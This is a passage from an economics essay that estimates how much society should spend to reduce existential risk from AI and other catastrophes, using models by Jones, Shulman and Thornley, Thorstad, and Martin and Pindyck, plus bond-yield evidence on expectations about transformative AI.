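The baseline and most of the variations leave out future generations, so they don't rely on the longtermist argument that most of the value at stake lies in the distant future. The last row adds a future population as large as today's and values each of those lives at twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. With consistent units, this is the only row where the assumed risk is clearly high enough to justify spending, and the best share to spend is 4.9% of GDP. If spending a year's GDP eliminates 80% of the removable risk, a 1% risk falls just short of justifying spending.

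Large budgets are still justified with the corrected units, but only if the risk is larger. With the other baseline values unchanged, an initial risk of 5% justifies spending 8.3% of GDP, and a risk of 10% justifies Jones's original 15.8%. The 2023 survey's median answer of 5% had no date attached, whereas Jones's model uses the risk over the next decade or so.

Jones also runs the model ten million times with random inputs. He draws the initial risk evenly from 0 to 2%, the removable share from 0 to 100%, the share of removable risk that a year's GDP would eliminate from 0 to 99%, the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million, and the time until the danger from 5 to 20 years. His results are:

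| | Average best share of GDP | Runs where at least 1% is best | Runs where zero is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people now alive count | 8.1% | 65.1% | 33.1% |
| Descendants count too | 18.4% | 84.2% | 15.0% |
| Initial risk of up to 10% | 20.7% | 86.5% | 12.8% |

In the runs where spending nothing is best, the risk is low and spending does little to reduce it. Such runs become typical when the units are consistent. When only people now alive count, spending nothing is best in roughly 85% of runs instead of 33%. When the initial risk can be as high as 10%, it is best in about half.

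These shares depend on the chosen ranges as well as the units, and nobody has evidence that the removable share of the risk is as likely to be 90% as 10%. The runs show how sensitive the answer is to its inputs, not the probability that a given budget is right.

*The Economics of p(doom)* finds that society should give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid existential risk, even if the risk is as low as the AI scientist Yann LeCun estimates. But its utility function values a year of life at about 430 years' consumption, so the finding can't confirm a result based on valuing a life at $10 million.

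### What a safety budget has to achieve

A simpler calculation using the value of a life doesn't require a formula for how spending affects risk. The United States has about 340 million people. At $10 million per life, cutting the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth $34 trillion to them. Dividing a programme's cost by $34 trillion gives the reduction, in percentage points, that it has to achieve to break even.

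| Yearly budget for ten years | Total cost | Cut in risk needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| $1.8 billion | $18 billion | 0.0005 percentage points |
| $100 billion | $1 trillion | 0.03 percentage points |
| $310 billion (1% of GDP) | $3.1 trillion | 0.09 percentage points |

At a 1% risk, spending 1% of GDP a year for a decade is worthwhile if it eliminates about a tenth of the risk. Many people would find a reduction of that size plausible. On Jones's baseline curve, the same spending would eliminate only about a thirtieth of the risk.

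That curve is based on a guess about how much spending a whole year's GDP would reduce the risk, which is weak evidence about the effect of the first few hundred billion dollars. The most useful safety work might be cheap, with returns falling quickly after that. In that case, the first part of the budget would reduce the risk far more than the curve implies, and a large increase in spending could be justified even at a 1% risk.

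Jones ends his slides with a smaller figure than those in the paper. He says it is straightforward to justify spending a third of 1% of GDP, or about $100 billion. By the break-even calculation, that spending is reasonable if a decade of it lowers the risk by about 0.03 percentage points, for example from 1% to 0.97%.

### Actual spending

No one publishes a complete account of spending on AI safety. The best current tally of charitable money is the *AI safety funder bulletin*, which lists eleven funders. Its entries add up to about $0.55 billion in 2025 and an expected $1.8 billion in 2026, although some money appears twice because funders give to each other. More than half of the expected 2026 total comes from Coefficient Giving, a foundation funded mostly by Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz.

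The 2026 total is about 0.006% of US GDP, so 1% of GDP would be around 170 times as much. Spending has grown fast. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation* cites an estimate of about $9 million for 2017.

The charitable total leaves out spending by governments and by AI companies' own safety teams. According to *A genealogy of AI safety*, a 2026 study of the field's funding and publications, government funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, and investors have put about $268 million into safety start-ups. Actual spending could therefore be several times higher. Even $10 billion a year would be 0.03% of GDP.

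Anyone making a fuller count would also have to decide which spending qualifies. The Straits Times' *OpenAI commits US$1 billion to cyberdefence effort amid AI safety scrutiny* (2026) describes a programme to protect essential services from cyberattacks, which reduces some dangers from AI but probably does little about loss of control. EconoTimes' *NVIDIA Commits $250 Million in Compute for U.K. AI Safety Research* (2026) reports a five-year pledge of computing capacity, worth about $50 million a year, with no cash grants.

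Philanthropists may have more money to spend on reducing the risk. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports that Alexander Berger, chief executive of Coefficient Giving, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI complete their planned stock market listings. That money would be spread across all causes, and even the full amount would be only 0.13% of GDP. A budget on Jones's scale would need funding from taxpayers or the AI companies themselves.

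In Gilson's interview, Jones says that the right amount to spend is "way bigger than anything we're spending now". The break-even figures support this if extra spending has even a modest effect on the risk, but they can't show that it does.

### What the money could buy

A commenter on *AI safety remains underfunded by more than 3 OOMs* (orders of magnitude), an online thread about the paper, asked how much risk reduction a dollar buys and said that many people working to reduce AI risk accuse others in the field of increasing it. Jones's model assumes that spending can be wasted but never increases risk. However, some safety work also makes AI systems more useful and may speed up their adoption, so it could increase risk.

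Lashkari asks what happens if people dislike unknown probabilities more than known ones. An especially cautious planner might choose whatever does best in the worst case she considers plausible. Whether this leads her to spend more depends on which cases she includes. If the worst case is a high risk that money can't reduce, she would spend nothing.

Safety research could also run short of people and ideas long before spending reached 1% of GDP. A budget of $310 billion a year would be more than $15 million for each of the roughly 20,000 AI researchers invited to the 2023 survey. Some of this could go to computing power, and higher pay would attract researchers from other work, but training them takes years. *AI safety philanthropic capital* (Chuzeville, 2026) presents a scenario model of how much of the expected new charitable money the field could use well. This concern is greater for sums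 a hundred times larger. In Jones's model, a dollar spent in the first year works as well as one spent in the ninth, so a fixed yearly budget would achieve less than his curve suggests if the field needs time to grow.

Slowing AI down doesn't require new researchers. In *I think we will be ok*, Gans argues that sharply curtailing AI progress is the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligence, and that this isn't happening because AI is too valuable. Lashkari points out that the model treats safety spending as separate from AI development, even though most proposed safety measures would also affect development.

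If reducing the risk means delaying AI, the cost is largely the growth that people give up. Suppose AI would add one percentage point a year to growth. Delaying it by a year would leave output about 1% lower in each later year for as long as the faster growth continued, a yearly cost similar to Jones's minimum budget. Whether the delay was worth this cost would depend on how much it reduced the risk.

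Some economists question the risk figure instead. In *Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025), Gans objects that Jones assumes a misaligned superintelligence would harm people. Gans thinks it would have little reason to, because people who find it valuable won't threaten it. His argument doesn't cover people who use AI to cause harm, which he considers the more pressing danger. Jones's 1% is meant to include that danger too.

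### Asteroids and the price of survival

Jones applies a $10 million value of a statistical life to a risk about a hundred times larger than the job risks it was estimated from, though people could at least pay gradually. He makes a bigger assumption when he applies a value based on separate deaths to the death of everyone.

In *Existential AI risk*, a published comment on Jones's paper, Chevalier (2025) looks for evidence in what governments already pay to prevent extinction. She chooses asteroids because a large one could kill everybody, and because one country's defences protect the rest. In 2022, NASA's DART mission changed the path of an asteroid that posed no threat to Earth but was large enough to destroy a city.

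Chevalier puts the annual chance of an asteroid strike fatal to the United States, or to a substantial part of it, at 2.4 in a million, and guesses that the programme has halved this. Over ten years, that would lower each American's risk of death by 12 in a million, avoiding about 4,080 expected deaths in a population of 340 million. On a generous estimate of $3 billion for the total cost, the government paid roughly $0.75 million per life saved. Jones's comparable figure, for people with 30 years left to live, is $7.5 million.

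If $0.75 million were the right price, every risk reduction required in the break-even table would be about 13 times as large. A decade of spending at 1% of GDP would have to reduce the risk by 1.2 percentage points, so it could not be worthwhile if the risk were only 1%. But the $1.8 billion a year that charities expect to give would need to reduce the risk by only 0.007 percentage points.

The asteroid figure is probably too low to use in this way, because the amount spent on a bargain can be less than the most the buyer would have paid. Chevalier avoids this problem by assuming that a further $3 billion would have achieved as much as the first. She accepts that the implied value of a life is higher if returns diminish, but still thinks spending is low by the usual standards.

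She offers two explanations. People may regard extinction as less bad than the sum of the individual deaths, or they may find very small probabilities hard to judge. She cites a 2023 survey in which 60% of American adults said asteroid defence should be NASA's top priority, which fits the second explanation better. If that explanation is right, low spending is evidence of a mistake and not of what people value. The same mistake is likely with AI, because nobody can calculate the probability of a catastrophe as astronomers can for asteroids from their orbits.

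### Who pays

Jones's model has a single decision-maker and doesn't specify who would spend the money. Chevalier thinks the natural reading is that each government spends on behalf of its own citizens. During the pandemic, people who stayed at home mostly protected themselves, and governments that paid for vaccines could give them to their own citizens first. A country that prevents extinction, by contrast, protects everyone, including people in countries that paid nothing.

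The best budget can depend heavily on whether countries act alone or together. This example uses Jones's baseline with the units corrected, takes "a year's GDP" to mean US GDP, and assumes that other countries value their citizens' lives in proportion to income. The United States acting alone would get 42 cents' worth of survival for its first dollar, so it would spend nothing. Because it produces about a quarter of world output, the world as a whole would get four times as much, about $1.70 worth, and would do best to spend 1.8% of its combined GDP each year. Every country could therefore refuse to pay for a programme that would benefit them all.

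Asteroid defence shows some of this pattern. Chevalier estimates that European spending per person is about half the American level, roughly in line with Europe's lower incomes, while other countries spend almost nothing. She expects the problem to be harder for AI because AI is also profitable. If the United States pays for safety research, other countries can use the results for free. If it restricts its own AI companies instead, countries more eager for the economic benefits may speed up and undo some of the reduction in risk.

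AI companies in a race face the same incentives. Jones suggests taxing the specialised chips that run AI and spending the revenue on safety research. The tax would make development more expensive, but if only one country imposed it, companies could move their data centres elsewhere. In his interview with Gilson, Jones also raises the possibility of international controls like those on nuclear weapons.

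## How future people and other dangers change the value of averting a catastrophe

Jones's spending model includes only one danger and, in most versions, only people alive today. Governments face several dangers at once, some of which could also prevent all future generations from existing. Counting future people can raise the value of safety enormously or hardly at all, depending on how long humanity would otherwise last. A given safety programme can also be worth more or less once other dangers are taken into account.

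### What people now alive would pay

US agencies already compare costs and benefits when they regulate roads and pollution. In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley apply the same analysis to nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI. They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people.

The risk figures come from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the chance of an existential catastrophe in the next hundred years at 10% from AI and 3% from engineered pandemics. The AI figure combines a 50% chance of human-level AI by 2120 with a 20% chance that it then leads to catastrophe. Ord also gives a 5% chance of full-scale nuclear war, which could kill billions without ending humanity. If the three dangers are independent, the chance of avoiding them all is 0.90 × 0.97 × 0.95, or 83%. The risk is therefore 17% per century,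 or 1.85% per decade if it is constant. Since a catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of the world's people, the average American has about a 1% chance of dying in one within ten years, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

Shulman and Thornley then add up the cost of a set of protective measures over ten years.

| Measure | Cost over ten years |
|---|---|
| Vaccines, protective equipment and other pandemic preparations | $176 billion |
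| A network that checks water and wastewater for new pathogens | $122 billion |
| Stronger enforcement of the Biological Weapons Convention | $0.8 billion |
| Measures against nuclear war | up to $10 billion |
| AI safety and governance | up to $10 billion |
| Total | $320 billion |

Shulman and Thornley round the total up to $400 billion and assume that the package lowers the risk of catastrophe during the decade by 0.1 percentage points. Across 330 million Americans, that saves 181,500 lives on average. At $7 million per life, the lowest figure the US Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion. They assume that the government pays the whole cost at the start and that the benefit comes only after ten years. Discounted at 7% a year, the benefit is $646 billion, or 1.6 times the cost. About 80% of it goes to Americans already alive, so the benefit exceeds the cost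 even if only they are counted.

These assumptions are deliberately cautious. The authors' best guess is a cut of 0.5 percentage points, for which they give a benefit of more than five times the cost (the same arithmetic gives about eight). With that cut, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefit is more than 20 times the cost.

The weakest input is how much the package reduces risk, which is a judgement. On the cautious assumptions, the package breaks even if it removes about a thirtieth of the total risk, which is plausible, but on the best-guess assumptions it must remove more than a quarter, which is much less plausible.

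The pandemic measures, which make up more than 90% of the listed cost, have better support. One estimate puts the cost of Covid-19 to the United States at $16 trillion, and a pandemic that bad happens about once a century. Lowering the yearly probability of such a pandemic from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, slightly more than these measures cost. That calculation doesn't require forecasting an unprecedented event. For comparison, the United States spent about $3 billion on biosecurity in 2019.

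The proposed AI budget of $1 billion a year is a tiny fraction of Jones's minimum budget and less than charities alone expect to give in 2026. At the cautious values, $10 billion would be worth spending if it lowered the risk by 0.0015 percentage points. Shulman and Thornley's estimate that current spending on AI risk is under $100 million a year is out of date.

### Counting everyone who might ever live

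Longtermists often give a different reason for preventing extinction, which is that an enormous number of future people would never live. Suppose humanity would otherwise last a million years, with ten billion people born each century. Extinction would then prevent 100 trillion lives. If a government valued each life at $7 million, it would pay up to $700 trillion, more than twenty years of US GDP, to lower the risk by one in a million.

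Shulman and Thornley say this argument "overshoots". A government that followed it might pay researchers large salaries to stay away from slightly risky technologies, build sealed underground colonies, and cut pensions and medical care to fund both, and voters would remove it from office. Shulman and Thornley therefore want longtermists to support ordinary cost-benefit analysis in politics.

They expect this compromise to reduce existential risk by almost as much as a strict longtermist policy, because the most effective measures already pass the ordinary test and later measures often add less than earlier ones. In their example, an engineered pathogen has a 10% chance of spreading and, if it spreads, a 10% chance of ending humanity, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories would halve the first probability, and early detection would halve the second. Either measure alone removes half a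 percentage point, but whichever comes second removes only a quarter of a point. This is a good reason to expect diminishing returns, but it doesn't show how quickly they set in.

Some projects, such as refuges where survivors could rebuild civilisation, would help distant generations but do little for people today. Shulman and Thornley would base funding for these on how much citizens are willing to pay out of moral conviction. An average of $5 a year per American would raise $1.65 billion a year. Shulman and Thornley think longtermists could persuade people to pay more, and cite a survey in which 23% of respondents judged extinction to be uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences.

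### Discounting future generations

The $700 trillion figure counts a life a million years from now as much as one today. US agencies use discount rates of between 2% and 7% a year. At 7%, a death a century from now counts about 1/870 as much as a death today, and at 2% it counts about a seventh as much. At 2%, all future years together count as much as 50 years at today's weight, so the $700 trillion falls to $35 billion. On the same terms, the eight billion people now alive would count for $56 billion. Including future generations would then less than double the value of preventing extinction.

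Agencies justify these rates by what the money could earn elsewhere and by people's impatience, ρ. Both are reasonable to consider when a person chooses between spending now and later. Many philosophers reject ρ when the choice affects different generations, since they see no reason why a person's wellbeing should matter less just because that person lives later.

Even someone who sets ρ at zero has to allow for the extinction hazard δ, because future people may never exist. If the hazard is constant, humanity can expect to last another 1/δ years. Stern's climate review uses 0.1% a year, which implies 1,000 years. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to criticism of longtermism, cites the economist Yew-Kwang Ng's view that Stern's figure is at least ten times too high, which would imply 10,000 years or more.

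Averaging the two hazards understates the expected length of humanity's future. If Stern's 0.1% a year and Ng's 0.01% are equally likely, the expected future is 5,500 years, the average of 1,000 and 10,000. A single constant hazard would have to be 0.018% to give the same result, which is much closer to Ng's figure than to Stern's. The low estimate largely determines how much the distant future counts, because humanity is far more likely to reach that future if the hazard is low.

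### Why the size of the risk can cancel out

In a simple model from Ord, which David Thorstad develops in *High risk, low reward* (2023), a larger risk of extinction is not more worth reducing than a smaller one. Let v now stand for the value of a century of human life, and r for the chance of extinction in each century. Humanity gains v for each century it survives, and the model does not discount later centuries.

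Let V be the expected value of the whole future. Humanity survives this century with probability 1 − r. It has then gained v and faces the same prospects again, so

V = (1 − r)(v + V), which gives V = v(1 − r)/r.

Surviving this century is therefore worth v + V, or v/r. Now suppose a programme removes a fraction f of this century's risk and leaves later risks unchanged. It raises the chance of survival by f × r, so its value is

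f × r × v/r = f × v.

The risk r has cancelled out. The table compares a high and a low risk.

| | r = 20% | r = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| Value of surviving this century | 5v | 100v |
| Rise in survival chance if a tenth of the risk disappears | 2 percentage points | 0.1 percentage points |
| Value of removing a tenth of the risk | 0.1v | 0.1v |
| Value of removing one percentage point | 0.05v | 1v |

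When the risk of catastrophe is higher, a programme that cuts a fixed fraction of it averts more danger, but the future it protects is worth less. A programme that cuts the risk by a fixed number of percentage points is less valuable when the risk is higher. For example, removing one point is worth twenty times as much when the risk is 1% as when it is 20%.

Even eliminating this century's risk is worth only v, the value of a hundred years of life for everyone, because the same danger returns in the next century. That is still a great deal. Thorstad disputes the claim that reducing existential risk has "astronomical" value, far above that of reducing poverty or disease. He accepts that some safety programmes may be worth their cost for people now alive, so his argument does little to weaken Shulman and Thornley's case.

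He also considers versions in which later centuries are more valuable, for instance because more people live in them. If value grows in proportion to the number of centuries that have passed, removing a tenth of this century's risk is worth 0.5v when r is 20% and 50v when r is 0.2%. If value grows with the square of that number, it is worth 4.5v and almost 50,000v. A programme that removes a tenth of the risk in every century is still worth only 0.56v when r is 20%. In all these versions, pessimism about lasting risk makes safety work less valuable.

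### If the danger passes

The answer changes if humanity only has to get through a short dangerous period. Suppose the risk is r per century for N centuries and then falls permanently to a lower level s. A future at the lower risk is worth v(1 − s)/s. Removing a fraction f of this century's risk is then worth

f × v × [1 − (1 − r)^N] + f × r × (1 − r)^(N−1) × v(1 − s)/s.

The first term is the gain during the dangerous centuries and can't exceed f × v. The second is the gain from a better chance of reaching safety. With r at 20%, *High risk, low reward* gives these values for removing a tenth of this century's risk:

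| Later risk per century | 2 dangerous centuries | 5 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6v | 0.9v | 0.4v | 0.1v |
| 0.1% | 16v | 8.3v | 2.8v | 0.1v |
| 0.01% | 160v | 82v | 26.9v | 0.1v |

If the risk r is 20% per century for two centuries and then falls to 0.1%, the programme is worth 16v. If r is 1% for those two centuries, the programme is worth only about 1v. A high risk now therefore strengthens the case for safety, as long as the danger soon passes. The formula's second term, which reflects the value of reaching safety, is largest when r = 1/N, where N is the number of dangerous centuries. With two dangerous centuries, this term grows with the risk until r reaches 50%. With fifty, it shrinks once r is above 2%, because humanity will probably die out in a later century even if it survives this one.

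Thorstad doubts that the risk will fall far enough or soon enough. If technology has made the world dangerous, more powerful technology could make it more dangerous. Ord and the astronomer Carl Sagan hope that humanity will become wiser, but Thorstad finds few details about how this would happen. Greater unity might help, since a world government would care about everyone's survival. But several countries already contain at least 5% of the world's people, so he estimates that unity could make safety at most twenty times as important to decision-makers. Settling other planets would protect against asteroids and volcanoes, but Ord puts the risk from all natural causes at only one in 10,000 this century, and a few colonists on Mars might not be safe from a hostile superintelligence.

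Thorstad also doubts that richer societies will buy enough safety. Some people think that advanced AI could end the dangerous period, perhaps by putting civilisation under a single authority that could manage the remaining risks. He leaves this possibility open, as too difficult to address in one article.

In the online discussion of *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils*, one commenter objected that the paper's conclusion depends mostly on its assumption of constant risk, which guarantees eventual extinction and so limits how much any safety programme can achieve. The commenter also thought that a much larger population should be harder to wipe out. That is plausible for dangers that strike one place at a time, but less so for an AI system or a disease that can reach people wherever they go.

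A stronger reply is that nobody can be sure the risk won't fall. *Extinction risk and longtermism* quotes the philosopher Nick Beckstead, who considers it overconfident to give humanity either a very high or a very low chance of surviving a billion years. Suppose there is a 10% chance that the risk falls from 20% to 0.1% per century after two centuries, and a 90% chance that it stays at 20%. Removing a tenth of this century's risk would be worth 0.1 × 16v + 0.9 × 0.1v, or about 1.7v. That is 17 times the value in the constant-risk model, even though constant risk is assumed to be much more likely. To keep the value close to f × v, Thorstad would need to be almost certain that lasting safety is unachievable.

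The largest estimates require risk to fall far below 0.1%. Thorstad (2024), in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk*, argues that leading calculations of the value of reducing existential risk contain three errors and that correcting them lowers the results substantially. The first error is to overlook how small risks add up over time. *Contra Thorstad on the Mathematics of Existential Risks*, a critical reply, illustrates this with a risk of 0.001% per thousand years, which would leave humanity with a 0.0045% chance of surviving a billion years.

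### Several catastrophes at once

In the constant-risk model, the threat of extinction in later centuries makes surviving this one less valuable. But when catastrophes leave people alive and poorer, the threat of one makes averting the others more valuable. In *Averting Catastrophes*, Martin and Pindyck (2015) measure what society would pay to avert such catastrophes as the largest share of consumption it would give up permanently. They find that it can be a mistake to avert every catastrophe for which the benefit of doing so exceeds the cost.

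The simplest example has two dates. Consumption is 1 today and would be 1 in the future, but two catastrophes will each halve future consumption unless society averts them. With no discounting and γ = 2, welfare is −(1/consumption today + 1/future consumption). If both catastrophes happen, future consumption is 1/4 and welfare is −(1 + 4) = −5.

Averting one catastrophe would raise future consumption to a half and welfare to −3, before counting the cost. If society pays a share w of its consumption at both dates, welfare becomes −3/(1 − w). This falls to −5, the welfare if neither catastrophe is averted, when w is 40%, so society would pay at most 40%. It would pay at most 33% if the other catastrophe had never been a threat. The second catastrophe makes the future poorer, so each remaining unit of future consumption is worth more. This effect occurs only if γ is above 1.

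Society would pay 60% of consumption to avert both catastrophes, less than the 80% total of what it would pay to avert each one alone. Suppose that averting each catastrophe costs 35% of consumption, with the second payment taken from what is left after the first.

| Catastrophes averted | Welfare |
|---|---|
| Neither | −5 |
| One | −4.62 |
| Both | −4.73 |

Each programme looks worthwhile when judged alone, since its benefit of 40% exceeds its cost of 35%. But averting one catastrophe makes the future less poor, so averting the other is then worth only 33% of remaining consumption. Because this is less than the 35% cost, the best choice is to avert just one.

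Dealing with the worst catastrophe first can also be a mistake. Martin and Pindyck give a case with three catastrophes in which averting the worst is best if only one can be averted, but the best policy overall is to avert only the other two. The two-date example can reproduce this pattern if we call its original catastrophes B and C and add a catastrophe A that cuts future consumption by two thirds and costs 52% of consumption to avert.

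| Catastrophes averted | Welfare |
|---|---|
| None | −13 |
| B or C | −10.77 |
| A | −10.42 |
| A, B and C | −9.86 |
| A and one other | −9.62 |
| B and C | −9.47 |

If society can avert only one catastrophe, it should choose A. But after averting B and C, it would pay at most 50% of its remaining consumption to avert A, which is less than the 52% cost. A government that started with A would commit itself to a programme that isn't part of the best plan.

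The usual cost-benefit rule still works for a few programmes that are small compared with the economy. Shulman and Thornley's package costs about 0.13% of US GDP a year, so these complications matter little for it. They would matter more for budgets like the 15.8% of GDP in Jones's baseline. Martin and Pindyck apply their method to seven dangers, which do not include AI. Mapping Ignorance's *Which catastrophes should be averted?* lists them as viruses, climate change, nuclear terrorism, bioterrorism, floods, storms and earthquakes. Which of the seven are worth averting depends in a complicated way on γ and ρ.

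These catastrophes destroy consumption, whereas a pandemic can kill many people and leave the survivors about as rich as before. The 1918–19 influenza killed 4–5% of people in Europe and the United States but had little effect on GDP. Martin and Pindyck (2020), in *Welfare Costs of Catastrophes*, account for such events by converting deaths into an equivalent loss of consumption. Most studies value a statistical life at between three and ten times a person's lifetime consumption. If the value is five times, a 1% chance of death is as bad as losing about 5% of lifetime consumption, so a catastrophe that kills 1% of people is far worse than one that makes everyone 1% poorer.

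They find that society should be willing to give up more than 10% of consumption every year to eliminate the threat of major pandemics. The amount is this high partly because the risk of severe economic slumps raises the value of preventing pandemics, just as the second catastrophe does in the two-date example. The threat of pandemics likewise raises the amount worth paying to prevent slumps.

The method is much harder to apply to extinction. Like Jones's calculations, it relies on values inferred from small risks, and Martin and Pindyck take no position on how much it matters whether future people exist.

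## What long-term interest rates should look like if markets expect transformative AI

Most of the calculations so far require an estimate of growth or extinction risk. Bond prices might show what investors believe about both. People who expect to be dead or immensely rich have little reason to save, so long-term real interest rates should rise if investors expect either outcome.

Chow, Halperin and Mazlish first made this argument in January 2023 in an online post, *AGI and the EMH*. EMH stands for the efficient-market hypothesis, the theory that prices already reflect the information investors have. The post pointed out that thirty- to fifty-year real interest rates were low, and concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely to arrive in that time or markets were badly underestimating it.

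The three economists turned the post into a working paper in November 2023, with new evidence and a more modest conclusion. Instead of offering a forecast, they recommended real interest rates as a promising tool for making one. By December 2024 they had retitled the paper *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates*, dropping the phrase "asset pricing". Christensen and Rudebusch (2026), in *Can Fiscal, AI, or Monetary News Explain the Rise in r\*?*, cite a 2026 version with the same central claim.

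With γ = 1 and ρ = 1%, certain growth of 30% a year implies a real interest rate of 31%. In the original post's data, real rates never exceeded 5%. Chow and colleagues report that at the end of 2022 the ten-year real yield was 1.6% in the United States and −0.2% in Britain. A British fifty-year inflation-linked bond had yielded as little as −2.4%. Anyone who bought it at that yield and held it to maturity would get back about 30% of the purchasing power they paid.

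### How far a yield can move

The 31% figure assumes that investors are certain of the boom. Suppose instead that they see a probability p that, before a bond matures in T years, AI will either kill everyone or make everyone so rich that the bond's payment is worth almost nothing to them. Otherwise life goes on as usual, and the payment is worth what it would have been without AI. The bond's price then falls by the factor 1 − p. Because a T-year bond with yield y costs e^(−yT), its yield rises by

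−ln(1 − p) / T.

The table gives this rise in percentage points.

| Chance of extinction or extreme abundance before maturity | 10-year bond | 20-year bond | 30-year bond |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.05 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| 20% | 2.23 | 1.12 | 0.74 |
| 50% | 6.93 | 3.47 | 2.31 |
| 90% | 23.0 | 11.5 | 7.7 |

These are upper limits, because a payment can't be worth less than nothing. A chance of extinction before maturity raises the yield by the full amount, but the same chance of a boom may raise it by much less. If growth jumps from 2% to 30% in year 25, consumption in year 30 is about four times what it would have been. With γ = 1, the bond's payment is then worth a quarter of its usual value, and a 20% chance of this boom raises the thirty-year yield by 0.54 points instead of 0.74. With γ = 0.5, the payment is worth half its usual value, and the yield rises by only 0.35 points.

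The test is therefore good at detecting near-certainty. If investors gave transformation a 90% chance within ten years, ten-year yields could be more than 20 percentage points above normal, which would be obvious without statistical analysis. This is why the post's firmest conclusion is about timelines of ten years or less. But a one-in-five chance of extinction within thirty years, which would alarm most people, adds only three quarters of a percentage point to a thirty-year yield.

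Detecting a difference of three quarters of a percentage point requires knowing what the yield would have been without AI, which nobody observes. Christensen and Rudebusch use four models to estimate the natural rate of interest, the real short-term rate that investors expect once temporary disturbances have passed. All four models use the prices of inflation-protected Treasury bonds (TIPS), yet on a typical day their estimates span about a percentage point. An error of one point in the estimated yield without AI would put p off by about 10 percentage points for a ten-year bond and 26 for a thirty-year bond.

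The next table shows how much this matters for the American yield of 1.6% at the end of 2022, assuming that any excess over the normal yield is due to fear of extinction.

| Ten-year real yield without AI | Chance of extinction within ten years that would explain 1.6% |
|---|---|
| 0% | 15% |
| 0.5% | 10% |
| 1.0% | 6% |
| 1.5% | 1% |

The same yield could come from investors who ignore AI or from investors who see a 10% chance that everyone will die within the decade. Ten-year yields were little different in September 2025. They had risen about 1.6 points from close to zero at the start of 2020, based on the sum of the average daily changes that Christensen and Rudebusch report.

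Low yields are harder to reconcile with the forecasts that expected transformative AI soonest. In 2022, Ajeya Cotra put its median arrival date at 2040. Investors who shared that view and expected one of the two extreme outcomes could have pushed the twenty-year yield roughly 3.5 percentage points above normal. In a 2022 survey, AI researchers gave a median date of around 2060 for machines that outperform people at every task. That date implies a less than 50% chance of such machines within thirty years, and a smaller effect on yields.

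*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (2023), like *AGI and the EMH*, treats low interest rates as a sign that investors don't expect transformative AI, good or bad. But rates can offer little support for so precise a figure, because moving from a 1% to a 5% chance within twenty years would change a twenty-year yield by at most about 0.2 percentage points.

Comparing maturities makes the test somewhat sharper. The prices of ten- and twenty-year bonds imply an interest rate for the second decade. A 20% chance that extinction comes in that decade raises this rate by 2.2 points, twice the effect on the twenty-year yield. The comparison also excludes anything that affects interest rates only in the first ten years, such as a temporary rise in the central bank's rate.

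### Where rates have gone since 2020

Christensen and Rudebusch make a similar comparison, because their natural rate is the average short-term real rate that investors expect five to ten years ahead. The four estimates rose by 96 to 147 basis points, with an average of 116, from their low points in 2020 or 2021 to September 2025.

If fear of extinction explained the whole rise in rates, investors would be expecting an extra extinction risk of about 1.2% a year in that later period. Evan Hubinger's estimate of a 10% chance within a decade implies a similar risk, 1% a year, so the rise is large enough that it could reflect serious fear of extinction.

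Little suggests that expectations of transformative AI explain the rise in long-term interest rates. Most of the rise came between 2021 and 2023, but OpenAI didn't release ChatGPT until the end of November 2022, and yields have tended to fall around the release of new AI models. News about government deficits accounts for about a fifth of the rise. Christensen and Rudebusch call the rest a puzzle and suggest looking at global causes, such as weaker financial ties between countries or investment in low-carbon energy. The cause is probably not specific to the United States, because Haver Analytics notes that the average neutral real rate in eleven advanced economies has recovered from about −0.3% after the financial crisis to roughly 1.2%.

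A puzzle of this size makes it harder to infer AI forecasts from bond yields. A 20% chance of extinction within thirty years would move the thirty-year yield by less than real rates have already moved for reasons economists can't identify.

Some commentators now think AI is affecting the bond market. A Reuters columnist writes that long-term bonds may finally be repricing for upgraded AI spending plans, but also blames inflation caused by oil prices. Halperin was less sure that anything had changed. In Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), an interview recorded that March, he discussed why Silicon Valley's growth expectations were not yet reflected in interest rates.

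### Whether expected growth raises real rates

The test also depends on real rates responding to growth in practice, but several studies have found only a weak link. Kurt Lunsford and Kenneth West, for example, found little long-run connection between growth and safe real rates in more than a century of American data.

Chow and colleagues think that such studies measure real rates badly. For bonds that aren't linked to inflation, researchers usually use past inflation to estimate what investors expected. In September 2023 this method would have given an inflation forecast of 3.7% for the next year, the same as the previous year's rate, while professional forecasters expected 2.7%. An error of one percentage point is as large as many of the effects researchers look for. Old bonds also carried a risk of default. In a long series by the historian Paul Schmelzing, real rates jump during the Napoleonic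 wars, probably because lenders feared that governments wouldn't repay them.

The relationship between real interest rates and growth also depends on the time horizon. When a central bank raises interest rates, borrowing and spending fall, so high real rates go with low growth for a year or two. Over decades, prices and wages adjust, and high real rates should go with high growth. A study that mixes the two horizons could find no link even if both effects are strong.

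Chow and colleagues avoid some of these problems by using inflation-linked bonds. They first compare real yields in the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada with growth over the following 10, 15 and 20 years. Higher yields generally came before faster growth, but the observations overlap heavily. The American ten-year comparison has 14 starting years, from 1999 to 2012, which include only two decades that don't overlap.

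Their main evidence comes from surveys in which professional forecasters predict growth and inflation over the next ten years. They compare growth forecasts with the yields on inflation-linked bonds from up to 14 countries. For a larger sample from 89 countries, they estimate the real rate by subtracting forecast inflation from ordinary bond yields. The table shows how many percentage points the real rate rises when expected growth is one point higher.

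| Comparison | Inflation-linked bonds: consumption growth | Inflation-linked bonds: GDP growth | Ordinary bonds: consumption growth | Ordinary bonds: GDP growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Levels | 0.65 | 0.60 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
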